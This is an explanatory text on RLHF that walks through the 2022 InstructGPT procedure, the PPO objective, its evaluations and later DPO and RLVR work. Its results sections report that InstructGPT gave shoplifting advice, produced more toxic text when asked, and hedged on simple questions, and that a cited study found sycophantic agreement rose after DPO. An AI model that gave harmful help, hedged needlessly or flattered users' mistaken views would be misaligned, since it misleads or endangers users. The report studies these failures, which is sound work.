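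With 10,000 episodes and four sources, √(K/M) is 50. As long as ω is well below 50, additional sources reduce the regret because their random errors average out. Above 50, the deviations dominate the regret. Shi and colleagues also construct a case in which a learner that pools all the answers and treats them as unbiased has a regret of order ω√K, which is 5,000 for ω = 50. They prove that no algorithm can avoid a regret of order ω in the worst case. An ω of 50 over 10,000 episodes is an average deviation of half a percentage point. If each source is off by five percentage points in every episode, ω reaches 500 and grows in proportion to K. The guarantee then no longer implies that the average loss shrinks towards zero, and adding more sources with the same bias doesn't change that.

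## How the 2022 training procedure maps onto the formal problem

In the formal problem, a learner chooses which behaviours to compare, and the result of each comparison can change what it tries next. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) instead collected most of the human judgments first, fitted a reward model to them, and then trained the policy against that model for 256,000 episodes without collecting more judgments.

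### The three steps

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors as labelers through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data company Scale AI. They had done well on a screening test that measured, among other things, how often their rankings agreed with the researchers'. Most of the prompts came from customers who had tried an earlier InstructGPT model in OpenAI's Playground, a web page for experimenting with its models. Customers had seldom sent plain instructions to the original GPT-3, so the labelers wrote the first prompts themselves.

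| Step | Training prompts | From labelers | From customers | What labelers supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 12,725 | 11,295 | 1,430 | A written response |
| Reward model | 33,207 | 6,623 | 26,584 | A ranking of 4 to 9 responses |
| Reinforcement learning | 31,144 | 0 | 31,144 | Nothing |

In the first step, labelers wrote a good response to each prompt, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate these demonstrations. They made two kinds of SFT model. They trained one for 16 passes over the demonstrations and used it as a baseline in the evaluations. They trained the other for two passes, with 10 per cent ordinary pretraining text mixed in, and used it as both the starting point for reinforcement learning and the reference policy.

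In the second step, labelers rated between K = 4 and K = 9 responses to each prompt on a scale from 1 to 7, then ranked them. A ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, which is 6 pairs for K = 4 and 36 for K = 9. The 33,207 prompts therefore produced between 199,242 and 1,195,452 pairs before the researchers dropped ties.

These pairs hold less information than the same number of separate comparisons. Nine responses can be ordered in 362,880 ways, so a ranking of nine conveys at most about 18.5 bits, while 36 independent yes-or-no answers could convey 36. A ranking also can't contain a cycle. Suppose a labeler comparing two replies at a time would prefer a brief reply to a thorough one, the thorough one to a friendly one, and the friendly one to the brief one. Any ranking of all three must contradict at least one of those preferences. One person's ranking of one set of responses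 therefore always fits some reward function, even when the person's underlying preferences are cyclic and fit none.

The researchers then trained a network with 6 billion parameters to give each prompt-response pair a single score, using the Bradley–Terry model to relate score differences to the labelers' choices. They used this one reward model to train policies of all three sizes (1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters). A reward model with 175 billion parameters might have predicted the labelers' choices better, but its training was less stable and it would have greatly increased the compute needed for the third step.

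In the third step, the policy receives a random customer prompt and generates a response, the reward model scores the response, and the episode ends. With 256,000 episodes and about 31,000 prompts, the policy generated roughly eight responses to each prompt. The second and third steps can alternate, with labelers ranking responses from the latest policy. Ouyang and colleagues did some of this, but most of their comparisons were between responses from supervised models.

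### The training objective

During the third step, the policy π is trained to make the following quantity as large as possible:

objective(π) = E[ r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π_SFT(y | x) ) ] + γ E[ log π(z) ]

In the first average, x is a customer prompt and y is a response that π writes to it. In the second, z is a passage from the data on which OpenAI had pretrained GPT-3. The researchers set β = 0.02 and γ = 27.8. (This γ is a weight and has nothing to do with the discount factor, for which the same letter is usual.)

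The term r(x, y) is the reward model's score. It is the only part of the objective that depends on human comparisons.

The second term is the KL penalty, with the SFT model π_SFT as the reference policy. The researchers included it to limit over-optimisation, in which the policy finds responses that the reward model scores too highly. The penalty is mild at β = 0.02. For a policy 8 nats from the reference, the distance at which Ziegler and colleagues held some of their models, the penalty is 0.02 × 8 = 0.16. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a response that scores 0.16 higher than another is preferred in only 54 per cent of comparisons.

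The last term is the ordinary pretraining objective, which rewards the policy for predicting text well. Ouyang and colleagues added it because their first RLHF models did worse than GPT-3 on some public benchmarks, such as tests of reading comprehension. For each episode of reinforcement learning, they drew eight pretraining examples, about two million in all, and added the pretraining gradient to the reinforcement learning gradient before each update. This doubled the training time. They called the resulting models PPO-ptx, which is what the name InstructGPT normally refers to. The models they called "PPO" have γ = 0.

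In a test on the smallest model, with GPT-3 itself as the reference policy, a stronger KL penalty did not restore the benchmark scores, even at β = 2. One likely reason is that the penalty applies only to responses to customers' prompts. The policy can stay close to the reference on those prompts and still change on other kinds of text, which the pretraining term covers directly.

### How PPO improves the policy

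To raise the average score, the learner needs to know how a small change in the network's parameters would affect it. For a single prompt, the average score is the sum of π(y | x) r(x, y) over all responses, so its gradient is the sum of r(x, y) ∇π(y | x). No computer can add up that many terms. But ∇π equals π ∇log π, which turns the sum into an average over the policy's own responses:

∇ E[ r(x, y) ] = E[ r(x, y) ∇ log π(y | x) ]

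The learner can estimate this average from a sample. It writes some responses and makes each one more probable in proportion to its score.

This estimate is very noisy when used directly. If every response to a prompt scores between 8 and 9, the update makes each sampled response more probable, including the poor ones, and the errors cancel only over many samples. Differences in scores between prompts add to the noise. The reward model was trained only to compare responses to the same prompt, so a response that scores 8 on one prompt and a response that scores 2 on another may be equally good. Subtracting a baseline, which is a prediction of the score, from each score reduces the noise. If the baseline doesn't depend on the choice in question, it leaves the average gradient unchanged, because the probabilities of all the choices sum to one.

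Ouyang and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), in which a second network, called the critic or value function, supplies the baseline. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works for text. After each token, the critic predicts the total reward still to come. Suppose it predicts 2.0 just before the policy writes an invented date and 0.5 just after. The date then has an advantage of about −1.5, meaning it made the outcome 1.5 worse than expected, so training lowers its probability. Since the critic can be wrong, PPO usually also counts later changes in the prediction, giving less weight to more distant ones.

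PPO also limits how much the policy gains from any one update. Let ρ be a token's probability under the changing policy divided by its probability when the policy wrote it, and let A be its advantage. PPO maximises the average of

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 0.8, 1.2) × A )

where "clip" replaces any ρ below 0.8 with 0.8 and any ρ above 1.2 with 1.2. If a token with a positive advantage had a probability of 0.10, raising it to 0.12 increases the objective, but raising it further does not. For a token with a negative advantage, the incentive to lower the probability ends at 0.08. The clip removes the incentive but doesn't prevent the change, since updates for other tokens can still push this one past the limit.

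In the 2022 work, Ouyang and colleagues sampled 512 responses at a time from the policy, split them into eight groups, and made one update with each group before sampling again. For the first group, ρ is exactly 1, so the clip affects only the later groups. PPO allows several passes over the same responses, but the researchers made only one.

The procedure uses four networks. The policy and the critic change during training, while the reward model and the reference policy stay fixed. Shen and colleagues say that PPO's critic roughly doubles the memory and computing required because it has to match the policy in capacity. Ouyang and colleagues avoided most of this increase by using a critic with 6 billion parameters, initialized from the reward model, even for the policy with 175 billion.

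### The formal objects and their counterparts

| Formal problem | Counterpart in the 2022 procedure |
|---|---|
| Context | A customer's prompt |
| Action | A complete response of up to about 1,000 tokens |
| Comparison oracle | The labelers, who rank 4 to 9 responses at a time |
| Link function | The logistic function |
| Class of candidate rewards | Every scoring function that the 6-billion-parameter network can represent |
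| Policies that produce the compared trajectories | Mostly supervised models |
| Goal | A high average score, less the KL penalty, plus the pretraining term |
| Measure of success | How often labelers prefer the policy's responses to a baseline's |

Two of these matches are only approximate. The oracle in the theory always returns a winner, but the researchers encouraged labelers to declare a tie when two responses were about equally good. Discarding the ties removes the most direct evidence that two responses have similar rewards. The theorems also assume that the true reward is among the candidates. For linear rewards this is a definite claim about human judgment, but the assumption is hard to check for a network of this size because nobody can say precisely which scoring functions it can represent.

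### One choice or many

Ouyang and colleagues call their environment a bandit, which treats the whole response as one action. But they also apply the KL penalty at each token, and their critic makes a new prediction after every token. Both features fit a formulation in which each token is an action.

In the token reading, transitions are deterministic, so all the randomness comes from the policy, as *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) points out. Kaufmann and colleagues see this as the main appeal of the bandit reading, because with no unknown dynamics to explore, the learner loses nothing by leaving out the intermediate states. Much of the work in earlier algorithms for unknown transitions goes into exploring those dynamics, which is unnecessary here. The learner still has to find good responses among an enormous number of possible ones.

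To give both readings the same total reward, training splits the KL penalty among the tokens. The reward for token t is

−β log( π(y_t | x, y₁, …, y_{t−1}) / π_SFT(y_t | x, y₁, …, y_{t−1}) )

and the last token also earns the reward model's score r(x, y). The logarithms add up to the penalty for the whole response.

The readings would differ if later rewards counted for less. With a discount factor of 0.99 per token, a response of 100 tokens would keep 37 per cent of its score and one of 300 tokens only 5 per cent, so the policy would learn to write less in order to reach good scores sooner. Ouyang and colleagues used no discount, and neither do most RLHF implementations.

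Treating a response as a single action changes how training assigns credit. The response gets one advantage, which all its tokens share. If an otherwise excellent answer contains an invented date, training makes the date more probable along with the rest of the answer, and only comparison with many similar answers without the date can correct this. A critic that predicts the reward after every token can single out the date immediately, if its predictions are accurate.

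In *From r to Q*, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) call it an "interesting contradiction" that developers learn the reward as if for a bandit but optimise it token by token. The reward model is not trained to identify which part of a response accounts for its score. In robot control, by contrast, developers usually assume that a trajectory's reward is the sum of the rewards for its steps, so the fitted reward already applies to each step.

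Text can also have a reward for every token. *DPO Meets PPO* (2024) replaces the score for the whole response with token rewards that add up to a total, and applies the Bradley–Terry model to the totals. Comparisons of whole responses can't determine how to divide the total. If a response has two tokens, rewards of 1 and 2 predict the same human choices as rewards of 3 and 0. Rafailov and colleagues use a known result to show that such differences needn't change the best policy, which stays the same when reward moves from one step to another in a way that depends only on the text so far. Moving reward can still make that policy easier or harder to find, because early rewards give the learner more precise information about each token.

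Developers still use both readings. Shen and colleagues describe a later algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), that has no critic. The policy generates several responses to the same prompt, and each response's advantage is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Every token in a response gets the same advantage. *SPPO* (2026) keeps a critic but uses it for only one prediction per prompt, which for a reasoning problem is in effect the probability that the policy will solve it. The method treats the whole solution as one action because a critic has trouble estimating how much each token in a long chain of reasoning contributed to a final answer that is scored only as right or wrong.

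### When a ranking is enough

For a single prompt, a ranking of the responses is enough to determine the best policy, because a policy can give any response with certainty. In the example of the bad knee, a ranking of the outcomes didn't settle whether to operate, because the patient could choose surgery but not recovery. The value of a policy on prompt x is the average of r(x, y) over the responses it gives, and an average can't exceed its largest term, so the best policy always gives the top-ranked response. If three responses have rewards of 3, 2 and 1, changing these to 300, 2 and 1 doesn't change which response is best. The learner therefore doesn't need to know the link function or to infer distances between rewards from the judges' inconsistency. The prompts arrive at random, but this doesn't matter because the policy can give a different response to each prompt.

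The argument depends on the policy being able to choose a response for each prompt separately. A real network uses the same parameters for every prompt, so an update that improves its poems may make its summaries worse. Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how large the gain and the loss are, which rankings within each prompt don't measure.

The gamble also arises in conversations. *SeeUPO* (2026) distinguishes single-turn tasks, which reduce to a contextual bandit, from multi-turn tasks, which have real transitions because the model doesn't control the responses it receives. Suppose an assistant can answer a vague request at once or ask what the user meant. If it asks, some users explain and get an excellent answer, while others give up. A judge might rank the excellent answer first, the immediate answer second and the abandoned conversation last. As in the knee example, this ranking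 doesn't determine whether the assistant should ask. The choice never arises in the 2022 training procedure because each episode ends after one response.

Reward sizes also matter because of the KL penalty, even for a single prompt and a policy that can assign any probabilities to the answers. Suppose the reference policy answers "yes" or "no" with equal probability and people prefer "yes". Moving to 90 per cent "yes" raises the average reward by 0.4 times the reward gap between the two answers, and gives a KL divergence of 0.368 nats from the reference policy. People rank the answers the same way whether the gap is 2 or 0.5, but with β = 1, the move improves the objective only in the first case, where the reward rises by 0.8, and not in the second, where it rises by 0.2.

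With β = 0.02, the same move raises the objective for any gap above about 0.018, so the size of the gap hardly matters for two short, common answers. It matters much more for long responses. Suppose the reference policy would choose each token of a particular 100-token response with probability 0.5. Always giving that response produces a KL divergence of 100 × ln 2 ≈ 69 nats, and therefore a penalty of 0.02 × 69 ≈ 1.39. This improves on the reference policy only if the response scores at least 1.39 above that policy's average. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a response with that advantage would beat one of average score 80 per cent of the time. For a response of ten such tokens, the required advantage is only 0.14, or a win rate of about 53 per cent.

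Doubling every reward has the same effect on the best policy as halving β, so a β of 0.02, for example, can be interpreted only relative to the scale of the rewards. The Bradley–Terry model sets that scale so that a reward difference of 1 should correspond to a 73 per cent chance that the higher-scoring response is preferred. If the labelers' choices follow a different link function, the reward model may still rank the responses correctly, but the penalised objective will weigh reward against closeness to the reference policy differently.

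### Where the procedure departs from the formal problem

The algorithms with regret guarantees choose pairs of trajectories whose comparison will be informative. In the 2022 procedure, supervised models produced most of the responses, and no rule directed the labelers towards comparisons whose answers were in doubt, so the guarantees for learners that choose their own questions don't apply. The outcome instead depends on coverage, meaning whether the supervised models already produced responses like those of a good policy often enough. Later developers repeated the cycle of comparison and training more often. In his textbook on RLHF, Lambert mentions five RLHF steps for Meta's Llama 2.

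The researchers fitted the reward model before training the policy against it, so its errors persist throughout policy training. The interface of Wang and colleagues collects human feedback on a trajectory whenever the remaining candidate reward functions give it different values. The 2022 procedure can't make this check because it uses a single fixed reward model. If the policy drifts towards a kind of response that the labelers never saw, the reward model still returns a score, and nothing in the procedure indicates that the score is an extrapolation. The KL penalty discourages such drift equally whether the responses are good or bad.

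The penalty and the pretraining term also change the goal. The goal in the formal problem is to find the policy with the highest reward. A policy that maximises the 2022 objective will usually have a lower average reward, because the objective also favours staying near the reference policy and predicting ordinary text well. Neither of these aims comes from the labelers. The pretraining term has no counterpart in the formal problem, since it is computed on passages to which the policy writes no response and which no judge has compared.

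In the theory, one reward function both determines the oracle's answers and defines success. In 2022, labelers gave the answers, but the model was meant to serve customers. Labelers saw only the prompt and had to infer what the customer wanted, skipping prompts that were too unclear. A customer who asks for a description of a kettle may need 50 words for a small box on a web page, but a labeler who doesn't know this may prefer a longer description. With more comparisons from the same labelers, the model would learn their guesses more accurately, but the guesses themselves would not get closer to what the customer wanted.

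While collecting training data, the researchers asked labelers to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness, but for the final evaluations they asked them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. So even a policy that fit the training comparisons perfectly might not have been the best one under the evaluation instructions.

Ouyang and colleagues evaluated each model by its win rate, which is how often labelers preferred its responses to those of the 175-billion-parameter SFT model. They chose that baseline because its performance was near the middle of the range. They did not measure regret and had little reason to, because regret is the total loss during learning, and no customer received the 256,000 responses that the policy generated in training. The quality of the final policy matters more, as in sample complexity, but measuring how far it was from the best policy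 would have required knowing the best policy's value.

A win rate compresses large differences in reward. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a policy that scores 1 point higher than the baseline on every prompt wins 73 per cent of comparisons. A policy that scores 6 points higher on half the prompts and the same as the baseline on the rest wins only 75 per cent, although its average gain is three times as large.

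## What the 2022 experiments measured

Ouyang and colleagues tested their models by asking labelers to compare responses to prompts from customers whose prompts were not in the training data. The test set held 3,196 prompts, fewer than two per customer on average. OpenAI's customers mostly wanted open-ended text. About 57 per cent of their prompts were for writing tasks or brainstorming, and only about 18 per cent were for classification or question answering. Labelers also marked specific faults in each response, such as ignoring a length limit.

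Labelers preferred responses from the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those from GPT-3, a model of the same size, 85 ± 3 per cent of the time (the ranges are 95 per cent confidence intervals). GPT-3 had not been trained to follow instructions, so the researchers also tested it with a few-shot prefix, a set of worked examples placed before the instruction. Two researchers each spent an hour looking for good prefixes, and the team used the one whose responses the reward model scored highest. Labelers preferred InstructGPT to this version of GPT-3 71 ± 4 per cent of the time.

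The researchers also trained GPT-3 separately on FLAN and T0, two collections of existing language tasks rewritten as instructions, using about a million examples from each. InstructGPT beat the FLAN model 78 ± 4 per cent of the time and the T0 model 79 ± 4 per cent. Both collections consist mainly of tasks a computer can grade, which are a small part of customers' requests.

The best-known result is that labelers preferred InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to GPT-3 with 175 billion. The evidence is indirect, because all the models were compared with a 175-billion-parameter SFT baseline, and the small InstructGPT model had a higher win rate against it than GPT-3 did. Win rates against a shared baseline predict head-to-head results only roughly. InstructGPT beat the baseline 73.4 per cent of the time, and the FLAN model beat it 29.8 per cent of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model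 with one quality score per model, InstructGPT should then beat the FLAN model 87 per cent of the time, but the observed figure was 78 per cent. The calculation gave the right winner but overestimated the gap, probably because each model is better at some kinds of prompt than others.

The test prompts came from customers using earlier versions of InstructGPT, which put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, so the researchers repeated the comparison on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3. The results were similar, although the larger InstructGPT models did slightly worse than before.

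### What each stage added

Ranked from worst to best against the common baseline, the models were plain GPT-3, GPT-3 with the prefix, the SFT models and the models trained with reinforcement learning. Adding the prefix cut the odds in InstructGPT's favour from 5.7:1 to 2.4:1 without changing GPT-3's parameters.

It is harder to tell how much supervised fine-tuning improved on a good prompt. InstructGPT beat the SFT model 73.4 ± 2 per cent of the time and prompted GPT-3 71 ± 4 per cent of the time, so the SFT model and prompted GPT-3 did about equally well against it. The pretraining term made little difference to labelers' preferences, so the gain over the SFT model came from the reward model and reinforcement learning together.

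But the 73.4 per cent doesn't isolate the effect of learning from comparisons. InstructGPT was trained on more human data than the SFT model, because it used rankings as well as demonstrations. Its training prompts were also more like the test prompts, since customers wrote all the prompts for reinforcement learning but few of those for the demonstrations. Demonstration prompts averaged 408 tokens, compared with 166 in reinforcement learning and 115 in the test set. Labelers' demonstrations averaged 38 tokens for their own prompts and 88 for customers' prompts. The SFT model was therefore trained mostly to give short answers to long prompts, while the test consisted largely of short requests for open-ended writing.

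The preference stage also changed the training method, since the policy now trained on its own responses, which a reward model scored. Ouyang and colleagues did not separately test the effects of the data, training on the model's own responses, and the scoring. To do so, they could have spent the same labeler hours on more demonstrations for customers' prompts, for example, or trained a model to imitate only the top-ranked responses. The baseline was also an imperfect comparison. Reinforcement learning started from a different SFT model, and the researchers used the reward model to choose the baseline from several candidates, so the baseline also benefited slightly from the preference data.

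Developers still seldom isolate what each training stage contributes, as *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) points out for reinforcement learning with automatic checkers. Each stage starts from the model the previous one produced, so results from a single sequence of stages mix the new stage's effect with the effects of earlier stages. For this reason, *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) compares five sequences.

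*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the controls missing from the 2022 work. Olmo 3 is a family of language models whose data and intermediate versions were published by the Allen Institute for AI. Its preference stage uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fits the policy to pairs of responses without a separate reward model. The preferred response in each pair came from a model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected one from a model with 0.6 billion, so no person had to judge them. Training a supervised model to imitate the preferred responses lowered its average score on ten benchmarks from 70.3 to 64.5. Training the same starting model to favour those responses over the rejected ones raised the average from 70.3 to 72.9.

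Additional good examples can't explain the gain in this case, because training the model to imitate them made it worse. The gain also didn't require a reward model or training on the model's own responses. The 2022 gain may have had different causes, since those experiments started from a much weaker supervised model and measured human preference, not benchmark accuracy.

The size of the gain also depends on the preference pairs. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) uses DPO to train the same one-billion-parameter model on each of five existing datasets. Depending on the dataset, the model's score changes by −0.5 to +1.2 points on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and by +0.3 to +5.5 on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions. Ettinger and colleagues found no improvement over their older preference data when stronger models wrote all the responses, probably because the preferred and rejected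 responses had become too similar. Scores rose when they included weak responses and used the worst one as the rejected response.

Implementation can matter as much as data. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that at first scored lower after DPO on the Olmo 3 pairs than before it. The model routes each token to a few of its many subnetworks, and a mechanism for spreading the load among them had changed the top choice for 54 per cent of tokens. Switching the mechanism off reduced the figure to 5 per cent, and DPO then improved helpfulness without harming reasoning.

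### New labelers, other languages and code

The labelers who judged the 2022 models had also supplied the training data, so the models might have learned the preferences of one small team. To check, Ouyang and colleagues hired a second group from the same vendors without giving them the screening test, which had selected the training labelers for agreement with the researchers. These held-out labelers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the training labelers. They also agreed with one another 77.3 ± 1.3 per cent of the time, compared with 72.6 ± 1.5 per cent for the training labelers.

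In a separate test of the reward model, the researchers divided the training labelers into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth, rotating through all five. The reward models predicted 72.4 ± 0.4 per cent of choices by labelers whose data they had trained on and 69.6 ± 0.9 per cent of choices by the group left out. (The paper's appendix reverses these two figures.) The drop of about three points is small, but all the groups came from one team working under the same instructions, so the experiment gives little evidence of how well the models would predict the choices of people with different backgrounds or interests.

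The reward models matched a training labeler's choice about as often as another training labeler would, but they may still have had room to improve. If all comparisons were equally hard, an agreement rate of 72.6 per cent would mean that each labeler sided with the majority view 84 per cent of the time, and a model that always predicted the majority view would match a labeler's choice equally often. If labelers were unanimous on 45 per cent of comparisons and evenly split on the rest, no model could exceed 72.6 per cent. Most comparisons in the training data had only one labeler, so those data can't show which case is closer to the truth.

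The evidence for other languages and code consists of examples. About 96 per cent of the training data was in English, yet InstructGPT wrote a story in French about a time-travelling frog when asked to in French. GPT-3 responded to the same request with more story prompts. When the request was in Swedish, InstructGPT wrote the story mostly in English. It also explained the purpose of a list in a short program, though not quite correctly, while GPT-3 answered that question correctly about half the time. The researchers picked prompts that illustrated the behaviour and did not count how often it occurred, so the examples show only that the model could sometimes follow kinds of instructions that were rare in its training.

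### Truthfulness, toxicity and bias

Some customers' tasks, such as summarising an article, require an answer based only on the supplied text. On these tasks, labelers found invented information in 21 per cent of InstructGPT's responses and 41 per cent of GPT-3's. InstructGPT had gone through the whole fine-tuning procedure and GPT-3 had no fine-tuning, so the difference doesn't measure the effect of the preference stage alone.

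TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, allows a comparison by stage. An automatic grader gave these results for the 175-billion-parameter models:

| Model | True answers | True and informative answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 28.4% | 25.1% |
| SFT | 51.5% | 27.1% |
| PPO, without the pretraining term | 75.5% | 75.2% |
| InstructGPT | 71.2% | 68.9% |

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) nearly doubled the share of true answers, but almost half of the SFT model's true answers gave no useful information. Nearly all the gain in answers that were both true and informative came from the preference stage. The result depended on model size and prompt. Human graders found the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT slightly worse than GPT-3 of the same size. When the prompt included examples and an instruction to reply "I have no comment" if uncertain, the largest InstructGPT answered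 truthfully 61 per cent of the time, compared with 85 per cent for the SFT model.

InstructGPT also tended to accept false premises. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories. It sometimes hedged on simple questions too. When asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could predict this accurately. The researchers suspect that the model hedged because they had told labelers to reward humility about uncertain facts, and the reward model learned to score hedged answers highly.

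A more recent side effect of preference training is sycophantic agreement, in which a model agrees with a user's mistaken view. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that the rate of such agreement in the seven-billion-parameter Olmo 3 more than doubled after direct preference optimization and stayed high through later training. The rate rose less when the preference pairs came only from a language-model judge than when they came only from pairing a large model's responses with a small model's.

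To measure toxicity, the researchers had the models continue 5,000 sentence openings, and an automatic service scored the results from 0 to 1. Without any instruction, the largest InstructGPT averaged 0.234 and GPT-3 averaged 0.231. When the prompt asked for a polite and respectful continuation, InstructGPT's average fell to 0.196, while GPT-3's was 0.233. When the prompt asked for the most offensive language possible, InstructGPT scored 0.400 and GPT-3 0.285. InstructGPT therefore followed both instructions more closely than GPT-3. The SFT model scored 0.199 with the respectful prompt, so the preference stage brought little further reduction in toxicity there.

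InstructGPT also followed harmful instructions. When asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, it gave practical advice, while GPT-3 only listed similar questions. Ouyang and colleagues consider this perhaps the models' greatest limitation. It is consistent with the labelers' instructions for training, which were to put helpfulness first.

The tests of social bias showed no improvement. They use pairs of sentences that differ in one detail, such as whether a mechanic is "he" or "she", and measure how evenly a model divides its probability between the two. An even split scores 1 and complete certainty scores 0. On Winogender, which has 120 such pairs about occupations, InstructGPT scored 0.737 and GPT-3 0.735. With the respectful prompt, InstructGPT's score fell to 0.696 and GPT-3's rose to 0.796. The measure is crude, because a model that always favoured the stereotype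 would score as badly as one that always favoured its opposite.

The SFT model was the most certain on this test, with a score of 0.503. Later work also finds that imitation alone can narrow a model's output, but the share due to each stage varies. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) estimates how many continuations stay plausible as a model writes a story. For the seven-billion-parameter OLMo 2, supervised fine-tuning cut this number by 42 per cent and DPO by 21 per cent. For the 13-billion-parameter version, supervised fine-tuning cut it by 15 per cent and DPO by 26 per cent.

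### Losses on public benchmarks and the cost of training

The preference stage made the models worse at some tasks that GPT-3 could already do. These are scores for the 175-billion-parameter models, where "zero-shot" means that the prompt included no worked examples:

| Benchmark | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2, reading comprehension (few-shot) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
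| DROP, reasoning over a passage (few-shot) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| DROP (zero-shot) | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| French to English translation (few-shot) | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag, choosing a plausible continuation (few-shot) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

Models trained by reinforcement learning without the pretraining term scored 18 points lower than GPT-3 on SQuADv2 and 13 points lower on translation. Adding the term eliminated the decline on SQuADv2 and about three-quarters of the decline on translation, and it raised the HellaSwag score above GPT-3's. It hardly helped on DROP without examples in the prompt, where most of the decline had already appeared in the SFT model.

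In tests on the smallest model, a weight of 20 or more on the pretraining term reversed the losses on SQuADv2 and DROP. But when the researchers doubled the training run to 512,000 episodes, scores on both benchmarks fell from above GPT-3's to slightly below over the course of the run. Labelers gave the best ratings to models with a KL penalty weight (β) of around 0.01 to 0.02 and poor ratings to those with β = 0 or β = 2.

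Fine-tuning used far less compute than pretraining. The largest SFT model took 4.9 petaflop/s-days to train and the largest InstructGPT model 60, compared with 3,640 for GPT-3. (A petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at 10^15 operations per second.) The preference stage used about twelve times as much compute as supervised fine-tuning but less than 2 per cent as much as pretraining. These figures leave out the labelers' work. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' prompts, spending more on this kind of training was a better use of money than training a larger model. The preference for the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model over GPT-3 supports this conclusion for following instructions, but the smaller model did not acquire GPT-3's knowledge or skill. With examples in the prompt, it scored 23.9 on the DROP reading comprehension benchmark, and GPT-3 scored 35.3.

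### Preference training beside checkable answers

Many developers now also use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks each response, for instance by comparing a numerical answer with the known solution or running code against tests. Some use it instead of preference training. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) says the model's developers did so because every prompt in their training data had an automatic check, so they could avoid the noise of a reward model.

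Lambert says in *Lecture 8* that developers turn to preferences when there is no right answer. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, similarly says that preference tuning works well for shaping a model's taste but poorly for correctness, and that developers often skip it for reasoning and agent tasks.

The Olmo 3 results only partly support this division of labour. Ettinger and colleagues report scores for their 32-billion-parameter Instruct model after each training stage. The model's preference pairs came from pairing strong models' responses with weak models' responses, and from a language-model judge. The last stage combined automatic checks with a language-model judge for open-ended chat.

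| Benchmark | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, chat quality as judged by a language model | 42.2 | 69.7 | 59.8 |
| AIME 2025, competition mathematics | 8.2 | 23.3 | 57.9 |
| LiveCodeBench, programming | 35.4 | 49.6 | 54.7 |
| IFEval, explicit constraints such as word limits | 87.7 | 87.3 | 88.8 |
| Safety | 92.1 | 88.9 | 89.5 |

DPO improved chat the most, as the division between taste and correctness would suggest, but it also nearly tripled the mathematics score and accounted for most of the gain in programming. The way the developers made the preference pairs may explain this. When a strong model writes the preferred response and a weak model writes the rejected one, the two often differ in correctness as well as style.

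Those scores come from one fixed sequence, so they can't show whether reinforcement learning would have produced the same gains without DPO. Ettinger and colleagues tested this on a seven-billion-parameter reasoning model. Its average over ten benchmarks was 70.1 after supervised fine-tuning, 72.7 with DPO added, 71.9 with reinforcement learning added and 74.1 with both. DPO added 2.6 points on its own and 2.2 points when reinforcement learning followed it, so the model mostly learned different things from the two stages. Each average comes from a single run, and the pattern varied by task. On IFEval, DPO lowered the score by 2 points, and reinforcement learning without DPO raised it by 5.

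None of these gains came from new human judgments. Even *Rufus-Air* (2026), which keeps the 2022 arrangement of training a policy against a reward model, relies on existing data. It takes its prompts from a public collection of human comparisons but ignores the labels, uses a ready-made open reward model and subtracts a penalty for length. Lambert notes that very few open models come with both openly available human preference data and an account of how the developers collected it. Little public evidence therefore exists on how much new human comparisons would add to a current model.

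Further training on other rewards can also reverse the gains from preference training. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 reasoning model scored 69.1 on AlpacaEval after supervised fine-tuning and 78.6 after preference training with DPO. Its score fell to 74.2 after 750 steps of reinforcement learning and to 69.1 after 2,300 steps. Between those two points, its score on IFBench, a harder test of following explicit constraints, rose from 47.6 to 68.1.

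## Estimating a reward from comparisons

The preference stage could improve GPT-3 only to the extent that the reward model's scores reflected the labelers' judgments. Ouyang and colleagues inferred those scores from the labelers' rankings.

### From choices to a loss function

Suppose the data consist of n comparisons, and in comparison i a labeler saw prompt x_i and preferred response y_i to response y′_i. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability of that choice is σ( r(x_i, y_i) − r(x_i, y′_i) ). If the choices are independent, the probability of all of them is the product of n such terms. Maximum likelihood estimation selects the reward function that makes this product largest. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and reversing the sign gives a loss to minimise:

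L(r) = −(1/n) Σ_i log σ( r(x_i, y_i) − r(x_i, y′_i) )

A reward model that gives both responses the same score has a loss of ln 2 ≈ 0.69 on that comparison. The loss falls to 0.13 if the model scores the preferred response 2 points higher than the other, and rises to 2.13 if it scores it 2 points lower. Each training step raises the preferred response's score relative to the other's, in proportion to the probability the model gave to the choice the labeler didn't make. That probability is 0.12 when the model favors the preferred response by 2 points and 0.88 when it favors the other by 2, so training corrects the model more strongly on comparisons it gets wrong.

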